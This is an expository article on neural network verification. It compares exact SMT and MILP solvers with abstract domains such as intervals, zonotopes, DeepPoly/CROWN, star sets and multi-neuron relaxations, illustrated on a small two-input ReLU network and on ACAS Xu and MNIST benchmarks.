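# Choosing between exact solvers and abstract domains in neural network verification

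## What a verifier is asked to decide

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves over a whole set of inputs. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the brightness of each pixel in an image into a score for each possible label. Running the network on an input only shows its output for that input, and there are usually far too many inputs of interest to run them all. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even if every pixel could take just two values, there would be 2^784 images to try, a number with 237 digits. A verifier is a program that either proves with a single argument that the network behaves correctly on all of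 them or finds an image on which it doesn't.

Such proofs take a lot of computing time. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, recommend them for safety- and security-critical uses, and point to diagnostic methods that need less computation for other uses.

### Properties and instances

A verifier is asked to decide whether a network satisfies a *property*, which specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout that region. A property is narrower than a claim such as "this network recognises cats correctly". *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that no verifier can prove that broader claim, because nobody can write down in mathematics what a correct answer would be.

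ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a widely used source of properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of a family of 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network scores the possible manoeuvres, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. One property, as Albarghouthi presents it, requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own aircraft is fast.

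Researchers have studied *local robustness* more than any other property. It requires that small changes to a given input leave its label unchanged. For an image x₀ of a handwritten 7, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and a tolerance ε = 0.1, the region contains every image x in which each pixel is within 0.1 of the same pixel in x₀. This is written as ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ 0.1, where the ∞-norm is the largest difference at any pixel. The condition is that the score for "7" exceeds each of the other nine scores.

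That condition consists of nine inequalities, each of the form "score for 7 minus score for another digit is above zero". To prove one of them, a verifier has to show that the difference is positive even at its lowest point in the region. Many verification questions similarly reduce to how low or how high one number can go.

Definitions differ slightly on what the label must match. Kwiatkowska and Zhang compare it with the true label of x₀, while König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compares it with the label the network gives x₀. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies x₀ correctly. When it does not, the second can still count the network as robust if it gives nearby inputs the same wrong label.

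An *instance* is one verification problem: a network, a property and a time limit. The time limit is part of the definition because a tool that can answer a question in an hour may not be able to answer it in a minute. The term comes from the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They give the example of an MNIST classifier with one image, one value of ε and one timeout. The 2026 competition had 3,618 instances, with time limits averaging about two and a half minutes.

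### Outcomes, soundness and completeness

A run can end in three ways. *Proved* means the property holds throughout the region. *Refuted* means the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition, such as an image within 0.1 of the 7 that the network labels as a 1. *Unresolved* means the run established neither, because time ran out or the method was too coarse, so the property may be true or false.

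Competition results use a different vocabulary. The specification file describes a counterexample, and the tool searches for an input that fits the description. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, so the property is false. "Unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. "Unknown" and "timeout" both correspond to "unresolved".

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, is not sound. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from sample points and numerical optimisation, and reports "unsat" if the estimate contains no violation, even if the search missed one. These results are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

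A verifier is *complete* if it settles every instance it supports, given enough time and memory. SuperSimple, another entrant, is sound but incomplete. It first searches for a counterexample, which is called an attack, and then computes bounds on the outputs. If the attack finds nothing and the bounds are too loose to prove the property, it returns "unknown", however much time remains.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) define completeness more strictly, requiring that the solver never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real. The second requirement matters because some methods compute a set guaranteed to contain all the outputs, and report a violation whenever that set extends past what the property allows. The part that extends past may contain no real output, so the property isn't refuted until an actual counterexample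 is found.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide every instance only if it has unlimited time. With a two-minute limit, it leaves many instances unresolved. In the competition, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unresolved instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

### Why the cases multiply

A typical network alternates two kinds of step. The first is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. If a network had only steps of this kind, verification would be easy because the whole network would be one linear function. A linear function reaches its maximum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the bottom.

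The second step applies the activation function, which is the source of the difficulty. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so an input of 3 gives 3 and an input of −3 gives 0. The function is linear on each side of zero, with a bend at zero. A neuron is *active* when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and *inactive* when its output is zero.

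Over a given region, the inputs to many ReLU neurons stay on one side of zero. A verifier identifies these neurons by computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's input, z. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out the usual scheme, in which a neuron is active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is at or below zero, and *unstable* if the current bounds allow its input to fall on either side. Active and inactive neurons add almost no work for the verifier, since it can replace the ReLU with z for an active neuron and with 0 for an inactive one without losing accuracy.

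Unstable neurons make exact answers slow to compute. Fixing each one as active or inactive makes the network linear on the part of the region where that combination occurs. With k unstable neurons there are up to 2^k combinations, each a separate linear problem. Ten unstable neurons give at most 1,024 combinations, but if all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were unstable, the limit would be a 91-digit number. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) mentions a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons.

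Some combinations of active and inactive neurons cannot occur. If one neuron's input is x₁ + x₂ and another's is x₁ + x₂ − 1, the second can never be active while the first is inactive. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that, in two-dimensional slices through the input space of MNIST networks, the number of distinct linear pieces at the start of training was about half the square of the number of neurons. For 100 neurons, that is roughly 5,000 pieces, compared with 2^100 (about 10^30) conceivable combinations. A slice is much smaller than the full input space, so these counts do not carry over directly to a 784-pixel image. A verifier also has to rule out the impossible combinations itself. The general verification problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every instance.

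### A network with four cases

A very small network is enough to show all of this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and it computes:

- z₁ = x₁ + x₂
- z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

Singh and colleagues explain their method with a network that begins with these steps, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example starts from the same first layer. At the input (1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal 1, so y = 2. At (−0.5, 0.25), z₁ is −0.25 and z₂ is −0.75, so both ReLUs output zero and y = 0.

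Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2 over the square of possible inputs, so both neurons are unstable and there are 2² = 4 possible combinations, all of which occur here. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the square and cut it into four triangles. y is a single linear function in each triangle.

| z₁ | z₂ | Part of the square | Formula for y | Largest y | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
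| active | active | right triangle | 2x₁ | 2 | any point with x₁ = 1 |
| active | inactive | top triangle | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | bottom triangle | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | left triangle | 0 | 0 | every point |

The first row follows from adding the two inputs, which gives (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. The true maximum of y over the whole square is 2, the largest entry in the "largest y" column.

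Four properties of this network are useful for comparing methods. Each has the full square as its region and puts a ceiling on y:

- y ≤ 4.5, true with 2.5 to spare
- y ≤ 3.5, true with 1.5 to spare
- y ≤ 2.5, true with 0.5 to spare
- y ≤ 1.5, false, for example at (1, 0)

The false claim is easy to refute by random sampling, since its counterexamples fill 9/64 of the square and about one random point in seven exceeds the claimed bound. Sampling does not help prove the other three claims. Even if a million samples all had y at or below 2, y could still exceed 2 somewhere between them, and ruling that out requires the four-case argument or some other proof.

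Instability depends on the region. In this network, if x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ is between −0.4 and 0.4, then z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.1 and 1.4. Both neurons are therefore active, so only one of the four cases remains, and y is 2x₁.

Whether a neuron counts as unstable also depends on how tight the bounds are. Suppose another neuron takes y − 3 as its input. Since y never exceeds 2, that input never exceeds −1, and the neuron is always inactive. A method that could prove only y ≤ 3.5 would have to allow inputs up to 0.5 and would count the neuron as unstable. In a deep network, loose bounds in an early layer create extra cases in later layers.

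### Exact answers and cheap ones

An exact solver accounts for every case, but tries to avoid checking them one at a time. It may be an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, or a MILP solver, which optimises a linear objective while restricting some variables to whole numbers, here 0 for an inactive neuron and 1 for an active one. Either kind would find that the maximum is 2 on the small network and settle all four properties. Given enough time, it would also settle them on a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, but it may reach the time limit first.

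An abstract domain is a family of simple shapes, such as boxes. Instead of working through the cases, the verifier uses one of these shapes to enclose all the values that a layer can take, then carries the enclosure forward to the output. The result is a guaranteed bound that is usually quick to compute and usually looser than the exact bound. Suppose this method establishes y ≤ 3 for the small network. That proves y ≤ 4.5 and y ≤ 3.5, but it leaves y ≤ 2.5 and y ≤ 1.5 unresolved, even though the first of these is true and the second is false.

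Both approaches can leave a query unresolved, but for different reasons. A complete solver that timed out might have reached an answer with more time. An abstract domain that returns an inconclusive bound will return the same bound if run again, so only a tighter enclosure or a smaller region will help.

Few current tools rely only on exact solvers or only on abstract domains. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) write in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that most modern verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with splitting into cases, which is called branch-and-bound. The entry list in Ladner and colleagues supports this, with at least ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition pairing bounds with splitting or some exact analysis. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on fast bounds and branch-and-bound, and also uses a MILP formulation for smaller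 networks. NNV, which came fifth, typically samples for counterexamples first, then tries a loose enclosure, then a tighter one, and finally uses exact analysis where feasible.

Handling an unstable neuron exactly can double the number of cases, while over-approximating it can loosen the final bound. The practical question is therefore how much precision to use, and on which neurons or parts of the region.

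## Bounding the network with abstract domains

Besides its family of shapes, an abstract domain needs a rule for each kind of layer. The rule takes a shape covering the layer's inputs and returns one for its outputs. A rule is sound if the returned shape contains every output the layer can produce from those inputs, even if it also contains points the network cannot reach. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this condition, which in simplified notation is f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)). Here a is the stored description of a shape, γ(a) is the set of points it describes, f is the layer and f# is the rule.

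Domains differ mainly in how they handle unstable neurons, those whose input z has a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero. They lose no precision on active or inactive neurons, and all the domains below except intervals also lose none on weighted sums. The ReLU formulas that follow therefore cover only unstable neurons. In the small network of the previous section, both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, and the true maximum of y is 2. The formulas assume exact arithmetic; a later section covers rounding errors.

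### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so the set it describes is a box. For a weighted sum Wv + b, it takes the midpoints m = (l + u)/2 and half-widths r = (u − l)/2 of the incoming ranges and returns Wm + b ± |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which for an unstable neuron is [0, u].

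In the example, each ReLU has the range 0 to 2, so the bound on their sum is 0 to 4. That proves y ≤ 4.5 but none of the other three properties. Both individual ranges are exact, and the error comes from adding them, because a box doesn't record which values occur together. For y to reach 4, z₁ and z₂ would both have to equal 2, but z₁ = 2 only at the input (1, 1) and z₂ = 2 only at (1, −1).

The method uses two matrix-vector products per layer, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. For L layers of n neurons each, that is on the order of n²L multiplications.

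Such coarse bounds can be enough if the network was trained to make them tight (see the section on choosing a method by hand). In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) used boxes alone on a robustly trained MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. The classifier labelled 94% of the test images correctly. With boxes, they proved it robust on 89.74% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and on 81.40% at ε = 0.2.

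### Zonotopes

A zonotope preserves some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards. It describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables:

z = c + G₁β₁ + G₂β₂ + … + G_pβ_p, with every β between −1 and 1

Each β has one column of coefficients, its *generator*, with an entry for every neuron in the layer. Because the neurons share β variables, terms can cancel when the verifier adds the neurons' values. In the example, β₁ and β₂ are the two inputs, so z₁ = β₁ + β₂ and z₂ = β₁ − β₂. Their sum is 2β₁, which lies between −2 and 2, whereas intervals would give −4 to 4. The smallest value of a linear function w·z + b over any zonotope is exactly w·c + b − Σ|w·G_j|. *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses this formula to check safety conditions.

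Gehr and colleagues brought zonotopes to neural networks with the verifier AI2 in 2018. DeepZ, from the same group at ETH Zurich and the same year, has a ReLU rule designed for the purpose:

ReLU(z) → λz + μ + μβ_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

On a graph of the ReLU, this is the strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin. Varying the new variable β_new gives every height within the strip. The same idea works for smooth activation functions. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* uses the slope of the chord from l to u and an interval for the remaining error.

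In the example, λ and μ are both ½, which gives:

- ReLU(z₁) → ½z₁ + ½ + ½β₃
- ReLU(z₂) → ½z₂ + ½ + ½β₄
- y → ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1 + ½β₃ + ½β₄ = β₁ + 1 + ½β₃ + ½β₄

The zonotope's largest value is 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3, which proves both y ≤ 4.5 and y ≤ 3.5. Its smallest value is −1, because the lower edge of the strip falls below zero wherever z is negative. A sum of two ReLUs can never be negative, and intervals give the correct minimum of 0. A finer domain can therefore give a worse bound than a coarser one, so a verifier can run both and keep the better upper bound and the better lower bound.

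The new variables β₃ and β₄ cause some of the loss because they vary independently, so the zonotope allows both approximation errors to reach their maximum together, even if no input causes that. A zonotope must also be symmetric about its centre, so it cannot exactly match the graph of a ReLU, which is not symmetric.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that the verifier adds a generator for each unstable neuron and none for a stable one. With p generators, a layer of n neurons takes about n²p multiplications. Since p can grow to nL in a deep network with L layers, the total can reach the order of n³L². Albarghouthi notes that limiting the number of generators saves time but reduces precision.

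### Linear bounds

DeepPoly, the method of Singh and colleagues' 2019 paper, gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, and the two need not be parallel. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, is mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, point out. For an unstable neuron the bounds are:

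αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

The upper line is the same as the zonotope's. For the lower line, both methods typically choose α = 0 or α = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

The verifier then works backwards from the output. It writes y in terms of the last layer's neurons and replaces each one with a linear bound in terms of the layer before, until only the inputs remain. To find an upper bound on y, it uses a neuron's upper line where the coefficient is positive and its lower line where the coefficient is negative. In the example both coefficients are positive:

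y ≤ (½z₁ + 1) + (½z₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Setting α = 0 gives the lower bound y ≥ 0, which is exact. The bounds on y are therefore 0 and 3. The zonotope gives the same upper bound but a looser lower bound, and it proves the same two properties.

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but the best value depends on the property being verified. Suppose the output were ½z₁ − ReLU(z₁), which equals −|z₁|/2 and has a maximum of 0. Replacing the ReLU with αz₁ leaves (½ − α)z₁, whose maximum is 2|½ − α|. The usual choices, α = 0 and α = 1, both give an upper bound of 1, while α = ½ gives the exact answer. α-CROWN (2021) searches for good slopes by taking gradient steps on the final bound, and it can stop after any step because every intermediate setting is sound. It cannot improve the upper bound on y in the small network because that bound does not depend on α.

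The verifier bounds each neuron by multiplying back through every earlier layer. Bounding all neurons takes on the order of n³L² multiplications, similar to a zonotope, and α-CROWN repeats the backward pass at each gradient step. Judging by the timings in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026), CROWN took about 25 times as long as intervals, and α-CROWN about 80 times as long as CROWN. The networks fit a simple analytic model under constraints on the signs of their weights, and these constraints made intervals unusually accurate. At eight layers, interval bounds were tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's.

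A verifier that uses linear bounds cannot apply several lower lines to a neuron at once. A ReLU's output is never below 0 or below its input z, but the backward pass can substitute only one lower line for each neuron at each step.

### The limit for one neuron at a time

Using both lower lines together gives a triangle on the graph of the ReLU, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Writing a for the neuron's output, the rule is:

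a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph between l and u, the smallest convex shape that contains the whole graph. A verifier that has only the range of z cannot bound that neuron more tightly with a convex shape.

*Star sets* are a domain that can represent these triangles. Like a zonotope, a star set is a centre plus a sum of generators weighted by variables, but the variables can be constrained by any set of linear inequalities, instead of each ranging from −1 to 1. For each unstable neuron, the approximate version adds one variable and the three inequalities above. An exact version splits the star at z = 0 and keeps both pieces, so the number of stars can double at each unstable neuron. NNV and nnenum both use star sets, and Albarghouthi mentions ImageStars, a variant for convolutional networks.

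With the triangle relaxation, simple formulas no longer give the tightest bounds, so the verifier has to solve a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Each neuron needs two linear programs for tight bounds, and each program includes all the earlier layers.

For the small network, the program maximises a₁ + a₂ under the triangle inequalities and the equations for z₁ and z₂. Adding the inequalities for the two upper edges gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so the maximum is at most 3. The program reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where z₁ = z₂ = 1 and the triangles allow a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, but the network outputs 2 there. Boxes, strips and pairs of lines all contain the triangle, so tuning those methods cannot bring the upper bound below 3.

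In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how much this limit matters. They solved the linear programs for every neuron and then for the output, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those from a much faster method by Wong and Kolter, in the same family as CROWN, and from an exact MILP solver with a one-hour limit.

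The table gives some of their results on *robust error* for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that have a counterexample within ε. A verifier produces an upper bound on this error by counting every image it fails to prove robust.

| Training | ε | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast linear bounds |
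|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | at most 26.41% | at most 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | at most 61.59% | at most 71.34% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | at most 17.24% | at most 18.32% |

On the normally trained network, solving the best linear program reduced the upper bound by about 9 percentage points. The exact solver reduced it by a further 13, even though it ran out of time on some images. The barrier mattered much less for the network in the last row, which was trained to minimise an error bound computed with the same kind of relaxation. The best linear program came within 3 points of the exact answer on that network.

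Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest ε at which each method could prove an image robust, using ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or attack-based training, that ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which a gradient-based attack found a counterexample. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, since a better one might have succeeded at a smaller ε. The comparison with the exact solver does not depend on the quality of an attack.

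They also proved that a popular alternative has the same limit. Every such optimisation problem has a dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound on the original. Several verifiers work with the dual because they can stop early and still have a sound answer. For ReLU and other common activation functions, the best bound from the dual equals the best bound from the triangles.

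### Several neurons at once

The triangles allow a₁ = a₂ = 1.5 because each uses only its own neuron's range. A joint relaxation encloses the outputs of several neurons together, using the combinations of inputs that can occur.

In the small network, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, and both lie between −2 and 2. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) therefore fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has half the area of the box obtained by bounding z₁ and z₂ separately. The sum of the two ReLUs is convex, so its maximum over the diamond is at a corner. Its values at the corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so every point in the joint convex hull satisfies a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. This gives y ≤ 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

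Computing this hull for a whole layer is impractical because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons. kPoly, a 2019 verifier also known as k-ReLU, divides a layer into small groups and computes a convex hull for each. A group of k neurons has k inputs and k outputs, so its hull has 2k dimensions, and computing it exactly limits how many groups the verifier can handle.

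Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replaced the exact hull with a sound approximation that takes polynomial time. PRIMA proceeds in four steps:

1. It forms overlapping groups, typically of three to five neurons.
2. It encloses each group's inputs with 3^k − 1 inequalities on sums and differences. For two neurons that makes eight, which are enough to describe the diamond above.
3. It splits each input shape by the signs of the inputs, bounds the ReLUs on every piece, and computes a convex shape around all the pieces.
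4. It adds the resulting inequalities to a linear program for the network.

Because this calculation takes less compute, PRIMA can process up to 100 times as many groups. PRIMA proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and it verified a self-driving network with over 100,000 neurons within a few minutes. It still doesn't capture dependencies among neurons that share no group, or dependencies beyond the sums and differences in step 2.

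A relaxation can be tighter than the triangle and still treat each neuron separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes ReLU(w·x + b) as a function of all the neuron's inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the small network this gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer. The full relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, but the verifier can find a violated one quickly and add inequalities only as needed. The limit that Salman and colleagues measured therefore applies only to methods that relax the activation function by itself.

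Semidefinite relaxations also constrain the products of pairs of values in the network. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) tightens these relaxations by requiring certain products to be non-negative. The resulting bounds often match the exact solution, but the problem is too large for standard solvers at practical scale. The method instead solves a compressed form of the problem, then searches separately for a certificate that the answer is optimal.

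The table collects the results for the small network. The cost column is for L layers of n neurons each.

| Domain | Bounds on y | Properties proved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | y ≤ 4.5 | order of n²L |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | −1 to 3 | y ≤ 4.5, y ≤ 3.5 | up to order of n³L² |
| Linear bounds (DeepPoly, CROWN) | 0 to 3 | y ≤ 4.5, y ≤ 3.5 | order of n³L² |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | y ≤ 4.5, y ≤ 3.5 | order of n³L² per gradient step |
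| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | y ≤ 4.5, y ≤ 3.5 | two linear programs per neuron |
| Joint convex hull | 0 to 2 | y ≤ 4.5, y ≤ 3.5, y ≤ 2.5 | exponential in the size of the group |

None of these domains can settle whether y ≤ 1.5, because the bound is false and refuting it takes a counterexample. The order of the rows is only a rough guide to precision on real networks, and some tools offer several domains. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes one such tool, PyRAT, which took second place in the 2024 competition.

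### What relaxations can and cannot bound exactly

We can't tell from the small network whether a loose bound comes from the relaxation or from the way the network computes its function. Many networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. Baader and colleagues therefore asked which functions have at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation gives the exact lower and upper bounds on every input box.

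Interval bounds can be made nearly exact. An earlier theorem shows that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box. Exact bounds are much harder to get. They exist for every monotone function of one variable made of finitely many straight pieces, but no network for |x| has them. The obvious network for |x|, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), gets an upper bound of 2 on the box from −1 to 1, where the true maximum is 1. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the problem to different inputs sharing an output, as −1 and 1 do here.

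For any convex piecewise linear function of one variable, there is a ReLU network that computes it and for which DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation both give exact bounds. With two variables, this is no longer true. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has exact bounds on every box, even with the triangle relaxation. For example, the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes this function. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

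*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this network to show that joint relaxations differ in strength. The network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has no other unstable neuron to group it with and also returns 1.5. A relaxation that includes the stable neuron carrying x₂ returns exactly 1.

Their main theorem concerns the strongest possible convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time, with no limit on how many neurons it treats together. For any convex polytope of inputs and any error, however large, some ReLU network makes this relaxation's bound wrong by at least that much.

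Their example, a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, shows why. The first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint and at least 1 at every point the layer can produce. The relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, although the true minimum is 1.

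Treating several layers together can still leave an arbitrarily large error. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than one, Mao and colleagues construct a network with such an error by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged, so that no group of layers contains both parts of the network that together cause the error. Treating all the layers together would be exact, but it amounts to solving the original problem.

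These theorems show that bad networks exist, but they do not predict the error on any particular trained network. On the positive side, Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent one for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on a given region. But their construction uses those exact bounds, so it does not help find them.

A more practical remedy is to split the region into cases, as described in a later section. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron relaxation under the worst order of splits, and in one family of examples it needs exponentially fewer. This comparison does not include the much greater computation it needs to bound each case.

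### Constrained domains and larger models

Recent work extends zonotopes to tighter shapes and larger models. A *constrained zonotope* adds linear constraints on the β variables. For each unstable neuron, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* adds the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which cut the DeepZ strip down to the triangle. On the small network, the bounds become 0 to 3, but the verifier again needs a linear programming solver to get the full benefit.

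Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, study a version with additional variables that can take only two values. These variables let the domain represent non-convex sets, which removes the source of the triangle's error. However, existing versions find their bounds with MILP solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially, so they have the same difficulty as exact methods. Winninger and colleagues use Lagrangian duality to make the calculation practical for larger models.

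Ladner and colleagues cite two domains from 2026 whose names place them in these lines of work. CLAD is a constrained abstract domain for neural network verification. ZonoGPT is a step towards a domain for large GPT models, the type of language model behind ChatGPT.

Zonotope and linear-bound analyses already scale to large image networks. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports interval, zonotope and DeepPoly-style analyses on networks as large as ResNet50 (2.94 million neurons) and VGG-16 (13.6 million). An analysis that runs at this size may still fail to prove a useful property, because the error from each unstable neuron can grow as it passes through later layers.

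Language models add operations that are harder to enclose than a ReLU, such as multiplying two varying quantities in the attention layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies zonotopes to them with the verification toolbox CORA. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a zonotope method on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 blocks of layers, to check whether the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers representing its input change slightly.

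GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and computing how every token's score changes with the input is intractable, so the method builds its zonotope only for selected scores.

A verifier can run out of GPU memory before it runs out of time. Standard implementations of intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN must fit all their weights and relaxation coefficients on a single GPU, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026). Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts two techniques for training large models to spread these matrices over several GPUs.

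## Deciding exactly with SMT and MILP solvers

Both kinds of exact solver first turn the network, the region and the property into constraints. An SMT solver then checks whether any input in the region breaks the property, while a MILP solver computes how high or low an output can go.

### Simplex with ReLU constraints

To prove y ≤ 2.5, an SMT solver adds the negation, y > 2.5, to the constraints that describe the network. An answer of "unsat" proves the property, while "sat" comes with values of x₁ and x₂ that violate it.

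An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver has two parts. One handles the logic, choosing cases and backtracking when a case fails. The other, the theory solver, checks whether the arithmetic constraints in the current case can all hold at once. For linear constraints it uses the simplex method, which keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations that express some variables in terms of the others. When a value is out of bounds, simplex moves it back and adjusts the variables that depend on it. It stops when every value is within bounds, or when a value is out of bounds and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, which means the constraints contradict each other.

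A ReLU with input z and output a isn't linear, but it can be written as a choice: either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0. General-purpose SMT solvers accept this form but may have to try every combination of choices. Katz and colleagues gave four such solvers eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each query. Two solvers answered none, and the other two answered two each.

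Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. It treats the ReLU as a constraint in its own right and lets z and a temporarily violate it. To repair a violation, it changes one value to fit the other, and simplex then fixes any bounds the change has broken.

The false property y ≤ 1.5 on the small network is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the solver looks for an input with y ≥ 1.6. All values start at 0, and one possible run is:

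| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | a₁ | z₂ | a₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.6 |
| Simplex raises y by raising a₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | a₁ should be 0 |
| Repair z₁, then simplex adjusts the inputs | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | a₂ should be 0.4 |
| Repair a₂, which also raises y | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | nothing |

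The input (1, 0.6) is therefore a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting into cases.

### Deductions that avoid splits

Repairs can repeat indefinitely, because fixing one neuron may break another. Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The split creates one case with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0.

The solver also uses the equations to tighten the bounds on each variable, which can determine whether a neuron is active without a split. For example, to check the property y ≤ 2.5, the solver can look for an input with y ≥ 2.5. Neither a₁ nor a₂ can exceed 2, so if they add up to at least 2.5, each must be at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so both neurons are active and y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. That is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5, so the property is true. Interval bounds by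 themselves proved only y ≤ 4, but the solver proves more from the same bounds by also reasoning backwards from the assumed violation.

Deeper networks usually need splits, but each split tightens bounds elsewhere. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed the rest.

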